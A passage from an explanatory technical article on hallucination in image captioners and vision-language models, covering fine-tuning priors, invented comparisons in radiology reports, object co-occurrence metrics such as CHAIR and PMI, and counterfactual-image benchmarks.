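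Random guessing among ten digits would score 10% on MNIST, so the model, which scored 0.26%, was no longer choosing from the labels in the question. After fine-tuning on digits, it answered "The airplane is 8" to a question about a photograph of an aeroplane.

The picture still influenced the answers, unlike in Norman's case. Zhai and colleagues tested the model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, whose classes include dogs, cats and ships, on pictures from miniImagenet. It labelled 74% of Arctic foxes as dogs and 18% as cats, 95% of French bulldogs as dogs, and 75% of aircraft carriers as ships. The fine-tuning data had no foxes, so the model answered with the most similar class in that data. The label "dog" is vague but correct for a French bulldog, and wrong for an Arctic fox.

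The measured loss depends on the scoring method. Zhai and colleagues also scored each answer by picking the label whose CLIP text features were closest to it, which turns "The airplane is 8" into a correct "airplane". On this measure, fine-tuning on MNIST lowered the CIFAR-10 score only from 68.10% to 61.95%. The model could still recognise most of the objects, even though it described them as digits. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 harmed digit recognition more, lowering the score from 46.13% to 12.78% on the same measure.

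The comparison most relevant to MIT Media Lab's claim used two training methods on the same data. The first changed only the adapter, the layer that converts image features into input for the language model. The second, LoRA, also adjusted the language model through small added matrices. After one pass through CIFAR-100, adapter-only training had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.71% to 64.54%, while LoRA had cut it to 3.29%. With further adapter-only training, accuracy fell to 52.26% after the second pass and 31.54% after the third. Because the data were the same throughout, these differences came from the method and length of training.

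The choice of data also mattered. One pass of adapter-only training on MNIST cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.20%. Zhai and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning data should be diverse. That is plausible, but digits also differ from photographs in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) shows the same effect in captions. It fine-tuned a model on bird species, then on counting, then on questions about pathology images, and asked for concise descriptions of unrelated pictures after each stage. The original model described one picture as "A white bed with a tan headboard and white pillows." After the counting stage, the model described the same picture as "There is 1 pillows in this image" and a picture of boots as "There are 2 boots in this image". The effect was strongest when training had changed the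 whole language model or its MLP layers, one of its two main kinds of layer.

Normal descriptions returned after the pathology stage, although that stage did not train the model in captioning. Questions about pathology would be unlikely to restore the ability to describe a bed if the counting stage had erased it. The paper interprets the fault as a temporary shift in the model's outputs. In Bayesian terms, the prior had moved towards counts, but much of the model's knowledge about pictures survived. Accuracy on an old task can therefore collapse while the underlying knowledge remains, which should make the model easier to repair, though its outputs are unreliable until then.

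*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of such a shift inside text-only language models. The researchers gave 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals the same unrelated web text and recorded the difference in their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. The average difference over the first five tokens reflected the fine-tuning topic. When the researchers added a scaled-up copy of this difference while a model was writing, the model wrote about that topic. One model, fine-tuned on false facts about baking, gave a cake recipe when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

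This resembles a prior, which also pushes every answer the same way whatever the input is. When the researchers removed the constant difference from the models, performance got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as one would expect from removing a prior that suits only one topic.

### Mixing in broader data

One remedy, based on Bayes' rule, is to add captions on other subjects. If a corpus has 95,000 captions on the theme and 5,000 on other subjects, adding 90,000 on other subjects lowers the prior odds of the theme from 19:1 to 1:1, so even slight evidence in a picture can determine the caption's subject. The new captions have to match their pictures, or the model will learn only a broader prior.

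Developers often mix data from the model's original training into the fine-tuning data, which researchers call replay. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that mixing in unrelated pretraining text removed most of the constant bias, but in some cases the model also learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting, but that a model with limited capacity will still forget something.

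This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) studied vision-language models that had lost general knowledge while being trained to reason. Replaying general data while adjusting the weight of each training objective both preserved that knowledge and improved reasoning scores.

*Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models that match images with text, and penalised them for moving their image features too far from the original ones. When it computed the penalty on the narrow fine-tuning images, the models kept a little more of their general ability but learned the new domain less well. Using generic outside images instead gave better results both inside and outside the domain. The original features of the narrow images contain little information about the model's other knowledge, so preserving them does little to protect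 that knowledge.

These papers measured text prediction, reasoning and retrieval, so we can only guess how much replay would reduce a captioner's overuse of a theme. The counting example makes the idea reasonable to test.

### Earlier examinations that the model never received

Medical report generators, which caption scans, have their own recurring theme, comparison with an earlier scan. Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's previous one, so they write that the heart is "unchanged" or that a shadow is "new". Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR, a public corpus of chest X-rays and reports, for 18 keywords of this kind and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. This figure somewhat overstates how often reports make such comparisons, because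 the most common keyword, "change", also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes", which describe a single picture.

Models that received only the new X-ray learned to write the same phrases. One report generator, R2Gen, wrote that "the cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are stable", although it had no earlier X-ray for comparison. Such a sentence can hide a problem, because an abnormally large heart can be stable too.

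The fault here goes beyond a skewed share of subjects. The radiologist had the new X-ray x and an earlier examination z, while the model had only x. Ordinary training therefore pushes the model towards

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x)

which averages over all the earlier examinations that a patient with this X-ray might have had. If radiologists wrote "unchanged" in 60% of such cases, a perfectly fitted model would give it a probability of 60%.

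Removing the comparisons from the training reports helps if the removal is thorough. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found references to unseen earlier reports in 43.0% of its model's output. Deleting sentences with such references from the corpus and retraining the model from scratch cut these references by 99.8%. The model's score for identifying the right medical findings fell by 4.0%, perhaps because the deleted sentences had also described the patient's current condition. The same pattern-matching program chose the sentences to delete and counted the references afterwards, so any wording it missed would have been neither deleted nor counted.

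Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) seem at first to contradict this in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*. Their model mentioned an earlier examination in about half of its reports, with an average of 1.34 such lines per report. They had GPT-4 rewrite nearly 20,000 training reports without comparisons to earlier examinations, then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten reports. The average fell only to 1.28 lines, and they concluded that better data alone could not fix the problem.

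Their own counts suggest another explanation. They had chosen reports full of comparisons, and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of those comparisons. The rewritten reports still had 23,169 lines with references, or 1.17 per report, so a model that learned to match these reports would hardly have improved. The data were still not good enough to test the conclusion.

The same imperfect data worked much better with another training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of reports for the same X-ray, raising the probability of the preferred report relative to the other. Here GPT-4's version was preferred over the original. DPO brought the average down to between 0.28 and 0.42 lines per report, below the 1.17 in the preferred reports themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its corpus, whereas DPO teaches it the difference between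 two versions, so the references that GPT-4 missed, which appear in both, did less harm.

The largest reduction in references may have made the reports less accurate. When a radiologist or radiology resident checked reports on 33 of the studies, 85% of the reports from the version with the fewest references had a clinically significant error, compared with 64% for the original model and 64% and 70% for the other two DPO versions. The sample is small, but I would not choose a version on the count of references alone.

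Deleting comparisons also removes information that doctors want, such as whether a shadow has grown. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) traces the invented comparisons to training on such reports without the clinical context and earlier studies the radiologists had. Supplying the earlier examination would give the model evidence for words like "unchanged". The corpus would also need enough patients with no earlier examination for the model to learn when to leave those words out.

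## Objects described because they usually appear together

In an ordinary captioner, the probability of one object depends on what else is in the picture, unlike Norman's prior, which was the same for every inkblot. The captioner may therefore mention an object only because the picture contains things that usually appear with it. Researchers call it object hallucination when a captioner mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

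In 2018, Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, reported that Microsoft Azure's image recognition service detected sheep in pictures of empty green fields. She wrote that it did this for every landscape of that type. It also misidentified real sheep in unusual places, labeling them as cats when they were indoors, as dogs when someone was holding them, and as birds or polar bears when they were in water. Shane attributed these errors to the network having connected the word "sheep" with treeless grass and not with the animal.

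Goats in trees were captioned as birds or possibly giraffes. Shane adds that Azure was notorious for reporting giraffes everywhere. She mentions a rumour that its training data had too many of them, but gives no evidence. Too many giraffes in the training data would also make "giraffe" more likely for every picture, which is a different fault from the sheep errors, since those depended on the background.

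Shane was collecting funny mistakes and didn't measure how common they were. She also used a second captioner, NeuralTalk2, and doesn't always say which of the two made a mistake. But researchers found the same pattern that year. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that recognition software could identify cows in Alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. To study this, they used camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures automatically. The background at each camera hardly changes, so they tested software on pictures from new cameras and found that it recognised animals poorly without the familiar background.

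### Measuring how strongly two objects go together

The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 captions, of which 1,000 mention sheep, 5,000 mention grass and 600 mention both. If the words were independent, we would expect both in 0.01 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 50 captions. They occur together 12 times as often, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is about 3.6.

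Counting shared captions alone would be misleading because common words occur with many other words. Suppose 1% of all captions mention sheep. If 20,000 captions mention a man and 200 of these also mention sheep, the overlap is what chance predicts, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero.

PMI is the same in both directions, but the probability of one object given the other depends on which is given. In this corpus, 60% of the captions that mention sheep also mention grass, while only 12% of the captions that mention grass also mention sheep. The second figure is the relevant one when a captioner has detected grass and might add sheep. In *VALOR-EVAL*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) used conditional probabilities like these, along with plain frequencies, to find test pictures that contain one member of a common pair without the other.

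Grass raises the probability of sheep from 1% to 12% here, which isn't enough to make a well-fitted captioner write "sheep" for an empty field. A treeless hillside might be enough if most people who photographed one did so because there were sheep on it. The captioner would still do better on its training pictures by checking for the animal, but the hillside is probably easier to learn because it fills the picture, while a distant sheep is only a few pale pixels.

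### The CHAIR metric

CHAIR, the metric with which Rohrbach and colleagues counted hallucinated objects, has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

The metric covers only the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a restriction that later metrics try to remove. It uses a list of synonyms to match words in the caption to these objects, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if COCO's labels or any human caption for the picture include it. Both sources are necessary because people leave many objects out of their captions, and the labels miss some objects that people would name. For example, COCO has a label for dining tables but none for coffee tables, which people also call tables.

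Here is a calculation for three captions. The first is the bench caption from Neural Baby Talk, and the other two are invented.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Objects not in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
| A dog catches a frisbee | dog, frisbee | none |
| A cat lies on a bed beside a laptop | cat, bed, laptop | bed, laptop |

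Three of the eight objects are hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 37.5%. Two of the three captions contain at least one, so CHAIRs is 67%.

### What captioners got wrong in 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioners on three ways of splitting COCO into training and test pictures. The Karpathy split is the standard one, and its training and test pictures are similar. In the Robust split, objects that appear together in a test caption never appear together in a training caption, though each may appear separately. In the Novel Object split, some objects never appear in training.

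On the Karpathy split, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an object that wasn't in the picture, depending on the captioner. The next table compares results on this split and the Robust split for the four captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues tested on both. FC receives one summary of the whole picture. Att2In and TopDown can weight parts of the picture differently for each word, and Neural Baby Talk builds its captions around the output of an object detector.

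| Captioner | Captions with an absent object, Karpathy split (%) | Robust split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Att2In | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| TopDown | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 7.4 | 6.2 |

TopDown's rate rose to 12.1% on the Novel Object split. The result on the Robust split is more relevant to co-occurrence because only the combinations of objects were new. The comparison is imperfect because the two splits also differ in their training and test images.

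Neural Baby Talk seems to be an exception, but its object detector had access to pictures from the Robust split during training. The new pairs were therefore not entirely new to it, and Rohrbach and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't completely fair.

Training directly for a higher CIDEr score often made hallucination worse. It raised TopDown's CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions that mention an object not in the image from 8.4% to 13.6%. Att2In's share also rose, from 10.8% to 12.2%, though FC's fell by one percentage point. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr doesn't penalise hallucination enough. If so, adding a likely object would tend to raise a caption's score, because the score increases when the reference captions mention the object and drops only a little when they don't.

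The mistakes were mostly plausible. Furniture accounted for 20–50% of hallucinated objects, and the most common was the dining table, often after the words "sitting" or "top". Captions also tended to add laptops to pictures of cats and chairs to pictures of dogs.

To look for the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two further models. An image model predicted objects from the picture alone, and a language model predicted the next word from the previous words alone. *Image consistency* is the probability that the image model gives to a wrong object. *Language consistency* is 1 divided by the object's rank in the language model's list of predictions. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where there was no fork, "fork" ranked first in the language model's list, so its language consistency was 1. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, but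 not fork.

TopDown was then tested with its parts removed one at a time. Replacing its map of image features, which records what is where, with a single summary increased the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 14.2% to 25.7%. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors agreed with the language model rather than the image model. As FC trained, its errors also came to depend less on language and more on the picture. The language prior therefore had the most influence when the captioner had the poorest information about the picture.

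### How one wrong word leads to the next

A captioner uses each word it writes as input for the next, so once it has written "dog", it draws the later words from the distribution for captions about dogs, whether or not the image contains one.

Rohrbach and colleagues tested whether naming an absent object affects the rest of a caption by comparing TopDown with a copy that couldn't name absent objects. Both versions always chose the most probable word, so their captions were identical until the original named something absent. The words after that differed 47.3% of the time. For example, a false "cat" could lead to a false "chair", or a false "dog" to a "frisbee". The 47.3% also includes harmless differences, because changing any noun can change the words after it. Hallucinated objects came late in the captions, on average at the sixth word of about nine, which also suggests that earlier words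 triggered some of them.

VLMs write much longer descriptions, so an error can affect more words. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared each word's probability with and without the picture, and found that the picture's influence declined as the text went on and that hallucinations came in clusters. A difficult part of a picture could cause several errors independently, so the clusters alone don't prove that one error causes another. But penalising poorly supported words early on reduced the clustering, as we would expect if early errors lead to later ones.

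### Changing which objects appear together

If co-occurrence in the training captions causes these errors, changing it should reduce them. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tried this without collecting new pictures:

1. They gave the captioner a list of the objects in each picture, in addition to the usual image features.
2. They simplified the training captions by removing adjectives, so "a small black cat" became "a cat".
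3. For about half of the training examples, they replaced one object with another in both the caption and the list. A person playing with a dog could become a fork playing with a dog. The image features stayed the same.

Their most successful method for choosing replacements kept a running count of all pairs and favoured the rare ones, which gradually evened out the counts. These are the percentages of captions with an absent object for two captioners, UpDown (a version of TopDown that works on regions proposed by an object detector) and the newer AoA:

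| Training | UpDown | AoA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| With object lists | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| With object lists and altered pairs | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the object lists. For UpDown, altering the pairs improved the rate by another half a percentage point, or about 25 captions out of 5,000. When the adjectives were kept, the version with altered pairs scored 6.5%, no better than the lists alone. Altering the pairs had a larger effect for AoA, and a still larger one with perfect object lists, where it reduced the rate from 4.4% to 2.7%.

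In another experiment, Biten and colleagues withheld either the image features or the object list from UpDown at test time. Without the image features, the version trained only with lists mentioned an absent object in 35.8% of captions, compared with 20.2% for the version trained with altered pairs. Without the object list, the rates were 9.2% and 9.8%. The altered pairs had therefore taught the captioner to follow the list more closely, but not to use the picture better. This makes sense because the fork was in the caption and the list but never in the picture. The method works only as well as the object detector that supplies the list, and the detector may have learned the same associations.

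These results support co-occurrence as a cause but suggest that better information about the picture helps more. Biten and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the visual features.

### Co-occurrence in newer models

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used PMI to choose likely but absent objects for 3,000 COCO pictures. For each picture, they added up the PMI between every candidate object and the objects present, then took the highest-scoring absent candidate. For a picture of a baseball game, this was a baseball cap. They also chose an absent object at random, in this case a statue, and asked VLMs whether each of the two objects was in the picture.

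Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified the random objects as absent 97.2% of the time and the likely ones 81.5%. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 94.1% and 64.9%. All five models tested did worse on the likely objects.

Khayatan and colleagues attribute the errors to learned co-occurrence rather than poor visual recognition, because the models did well on present objects and random absent ones. These results don't fully support this conclusion, because an object that belongs in a scene often resembles something that is there. A batter's helmet looks much like a baseball cap, for example, while nothing on the field looks like a statue. Some of the "absent" objects may also have been present, because software did the checking and is more likely to have overlooked a cap than a statue.

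Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, took a different approach and varied the surroundings of a single object. GPT-4 proposed up to 32 things that commonly appear with it, and an object detector sorted pictures by whether they contained each one. For birds, one such cue was a feeder. They then asked VLMs whether the object was in the picture. These are the percentages of "yes" answers on COCO, averaged over the kinds of object:

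| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

The models made both of the errors Shane described. They reported absent objects more often when the usual surroundings were present, and missed real objects more often when those surroundings were missing. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse.

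Hosseini and colleagues report only the strongest cue for each object, so the gaps are larger than they would be for a typical cue. They also warn against using the figures to rank the models. Qwen3.5 had the lowest hallucination rates on COCO, but on ImageNet its rate with the cue was 18.8%, higher than Qwen2-VL's 12.1%. Qwen3.5 dates from 2026, so the problem isn't confined to old models, but it is a small model, and neither group tested the largest current systems.

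Both experiments used yes-or-no questions, which name the object for the model. A captioner has to name objects without that prompt, so its error rates could be quite different. Hosseini and colleagues found the same biases in free descriptions, but reported only examples, not an error rate.

Neither experiment measured co-occurrence in the models' training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, did so for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They calculated the PMI of word pairs in LAION-400M, a public corpus of 400 million pictures with web text, and tested a CLIP model trained on it. The test used 200,000 AI-generated pictures, each combining an object that CLIP had to name with a second thing.

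CLIP's accuracy rose steadily with the pair's PMI (correlation 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of objects onto real photographs. On these images, the correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Training CLIP on photographs with pasted objects almost closed this gap on new photographs of the same kind, but made little difference on the generated pictures.

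Many VLMs use CLIP as their image encoder. Qu and Xie built a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the same CLIP family and asked it questions about photographs. The model was 15 points more accurate on open questions in the top 5% of PMI than on those in the bottom 5%. It also answered "yes" more often when the things in a question commonly occur together. They interpret this as a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the picture contains, but they measured it only on questions where "yes" was correct. The result is consistent with their interpretation but doesn't establish that high PMI causes false answers.

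Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, seem to disagree. They tested CLIP on pictures containing combinations of objects that never occurred in its training corpus, and could accurately predict its performance from how often each individual object occurred there. They conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

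Both findings can be true, since a model may handle new combinations of common objects fairly well and still do better on familiar ones. None of the combinations in Wiedemer and colleagues' test had occurred in training, so the test couldn't measure how much a familiar combination would have helped. The disagreement matters for anyone building a corpus, because it is feasible to balance the counts of single objects, as Wiedemer and colleagues recommend, but not to include every pair.

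### Strong priors and weak evidence

The main alternative explanation is that the image encoder supplies poor information. The two explanations are hard to separate because, by Bayes' rule, a prior that is too strong can produce the same wrong caption as evidence that is too weak.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, argue that the language model is the main cause of these errors. They took yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, selected those LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and tested its CLIP encoder alone on them. The encoder was right 83.0% of the time, which they take as proof that it had the necessary information.

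Their other figures undermine this. The encoder's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If "present" is the positive answer, as is usual in this test, these numbers imply that in about 82% of the pictures the object was present and LLaVA had denied it. In the other 18%, LLaVA had reported an object that wasn't there, and the encoder was right in only about 15% of these cases. Answering "present" every time would have scored 82%. The encoder could detect objects that LLaVA missed, but it mostly shared LLaVA's false detections.

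Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with those of its language model without the picture. The two were closer when LLaVA was wrong. In one example, a picture showed six dwarfs with Snow White, and LLaVA answered "seven" with or without the picture. This result isn't conclusive either, because weak evidence leaves the answer close to the prior, whether the prior is good or bad.

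Changing one part of a model while keeping the rest fixed provides better evidence. Ren and colleagues changed the influence of the language prior. The simplest version of their method squares each word's probability with the picture, divides it by the probability without the picture, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives "whale" 60% and "bear" 40% for a picture of a bear, but 75% and 25% without the picture. The new weights are 0.36/0.75 = 0.48 for "whale" and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 for "bear", which rescale to 43% and 57%. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about objects by up to 6.45 points without changing the encoder, so the language prior must have contributed to the errors.

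Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, compared vision-language models (VLMs) with different image encoders. They tested whether the VLMs gave a higher probability to a correct caption or to a copy in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted one error. Models with CLIP made fewer errors about which objects were present, while models with DINOv2 did better on colours and actions. An encoder trained to read text led to fewer errors about written text. The encoder therefore affects which mistakes a model makes, although choosing between two captions is easier than writing one.

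*Revisit What You See* (2025) examined 500 captions, 176 of which named something absent from the picture. Averaged over all the words, objects in the picture had a higher probability than hallucinated ones, but the reverse was true when the researchers removed the image. At the 190 steps where the model went wrong, the hallucinated objects were more probable with or without the image, though the true objects were not far behind. This suggests that the model usually had some information about the right objects, but not enough to prevent the error.

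The wording of a request can also lead a model to describe absent objects. Khayatan and colleagues asked questions such as "What is the color of the chair?" about objects that were likely to be in the image but were absent. Qwen2.5-VL rejected the false assumption 64.8% of the time and InternVL3.5 41.6%. Both models identified the object as absent more often when asked simply whether it was there. A neutral captioning instruction avoids this problem, but an instruction to describe the sheep in a picture would not.

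A model that gives the same default answer to every question can also appear to know which objects usually appear together. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that models given only noise averaged over 95% on questions about ordinary pictures, and much less on questions about counterintuitive ones. The paper attributes this to co-occurrence, but the questions were about anomalies, so a model that always answered that nothing was unusual might do just as well.

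The image encoder may itself have learned which objects usually appear together, a possibility that the contrast between language and vision leaves out. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features from an image encoder, with no language model involved. The classifiers recognised objects about 6 percentage points less often on average without their usual surroundings, roughly the same drop as for the full Qwen2-VL model. Qu and Xie's results for CLIP also suggest this, although CLIP learns from text as well.

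If part of the bias is in the image features, we shouldn't expect different instructions to remove it. Hosseini and colleagues told models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds. When the cue was present but the object was absent, the rate of false "yes" answers rose from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 24.6% for LLaVA-1.6. Asking the models to describe the picture first reduced the rates to 4.0% and 5.6%, but both models then missed more objects that appeared without their usual surroundings.

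## Tests with altered, blank and missing images

A wrong caption rarely shows whether the evidence was too weak or the prior too strong. A more direct test is to change the picture in a known way, keep the request the same, and check whether the description changes. If the edited picture shows a dog with five legs and the model still reports four, it hasn't counted the legs correctly. If the model gives the same answer without a picture, the picture may have contributed nothing. Ordinary photographs of dogs wouldn't expose a failure to count, because a model that has learned from text that dogs have four legs can score 100% on them without counting.

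### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, built a benchmark called VLMBias from counterfactual images, which are pictures edited to contradict what is usually true. They made the animal pictures in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals.
2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated side views of each one.
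3. The same model added a leg to each animal.
4. People looked through the results and kept one good picture per animal, in which the extra leg was clearly visible.

This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also altered the logos of car and shoe brands, for example by giving Adidas a fourth stripe. Code drew the flags, chess pieces and game boards, each with a small change such as a missing star or an extra row. Another task used optical illusions, some altered so that the textbook answer was wrong, and a final one used grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The whole set has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes.

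The questions in VLMBias were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so only the picture suggested the usual answer. Some earlier benchmarks put a false statement in the question, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording.

Besides accuracy, Vo and colleagues measured the *bias rate*, the share of answers that match the expected wrong answer, such as "4" for a five-legged dog. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, each scored 100% on 66 unaltered pictures. On the VLMBias counting tasks and illusions, their accuracy averaged 17.05% and their bias rate 75.70%. Of the two later models tested, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 30.72% and a bias rate of 57.36%, and Grok-4 had 17.71% and 54.32%.

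| Task | Mean accuracy of the five models (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.12 | 4.76 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26 | 18.15 |
| Parts of logos | 6.13 | 14.95 |
| Stars and stripes of flags | 9.25 | 25.83 |
| Contents of the odd cell in a grid | 22.44 | 18.15 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 | 84.72 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 | 48.48 |

The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions and half of the pictures are unaltered, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores 50%. Without the illusions, the five models average 11.4%. Much of GPT-5's advantage comes from the chess pieces, and it still gets nearly all the animals wrong.

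Removing the backgrounds raised the five models' accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and cut the bias rate to 35.12%. The bias rate fell about twice as far as accuracy rose, which suggests that roughly half of the answers that stopped matching the usual count were still wrong. The backgrounds make the usual answer more likely, but the models also have trouble counting without them.

A model can base its expectation on the rest of the same image, so a high bias rate does not necessarily come from the training corpus. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns in the grids, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43.45% of the answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

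### Recalling or miscounting?

Most of the edits in VLMBias change a count by one. If a model miscounts five legs by one, it will often answer "four", which is also what it would answer from memory. The bias rate does not distinguish miscounting from answering from memory.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of changes, such as a rabbit with four ears or a giraffe with five heads. They generated 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, checked each pair by hand, and kept most counts small so they would be easy to make. People looked at each picture for a few seconds and chose among four numbers. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 98.9% of ordinary pictures and 97.5% of altered ones.

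Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They chose the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors matched the usual count. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, about a third would have matched. When they completed a sentence with their own number, the proportion was still about 74%. Simple miscounting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors.

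The models include two from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on altered ones, less than the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). These tests ran with the models' reasoning mode off. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points.

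Models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with parts removed and 22–36% of pictures with parts added. This may be partly because a dog with three visible legs in an ordinary photograph usually has a fourth hidden behind the others, so the answer "four" is usually right.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name isn't the main cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, presumably because the model was less likely to recognise the animal. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised it by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues got a smaller gain, 1.87 points, from telling models to use only what was visible.

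To test whether a model has the right information but fails to use it, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM, to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time, while the full model was right 49.71% of the time, which is chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

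That may be true, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, and the classifier may have learned to detect traces of it, much as networks can identify a corpus from traces of resizing. The full model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five. It should have no strong bias toward either number of rectangles, so at least some of its errors with legs are probably due to poor counting.

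Larger models don't reliably do better. In VLMBias, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a bias rate of 67.94%, compared with 52.56% for the 7-billion version. In CounterCount, however, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in every open model family except Gemma-3.

### From counts to descriptions

These results can't be converted directly into an error rate for captions. A counting question forces the model to give a number, while a captioner can write "a dog runs across a lawn", which is true however many legs the dog has. The caption is still poor, because it leaves out the most unusual thing in the picture.

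Most counts in captions are of separate things, such as people at a table or cups on a shelf. A model's prior is much weaker for the number of cups on a shelf than for the number of legs on a dog, so these tests probably overstate how often captions get such counts wrong. The tests are a better guide to captions of familiar things with an unusual detail, such as a damaged road sign or a misprinted label.

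A developer could adapt the test by asking for a free description of both pictures in each pair, then sorting the descriptions of the altered pictures by whether they give the altered detail, the usual one, or neither. Suppose 10 out of 100 give the altered number of legs, 30 give the usual number and 60 don't mention it. The bias rate is 30% across all descriptions but 75% across those that give a number. Both figures are useful, since a captioner can lower the first just by writing less.

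Tests that remove whole objects are closer to ordinary captioning. Vo and colleagues cite earlier work that erased common objects from scenes and found that VLMs often still reported the objects as present.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the image altogether. They call it a mirage when a model describes an image it never received and gives no sign of doubt. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including medical scans, birds, maps and handwriting. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

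They sent each question as text, with no image and no mention that one was missing. If a question could also make sense without a picture, they added the sentence "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. It averaged more than 60% across the models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

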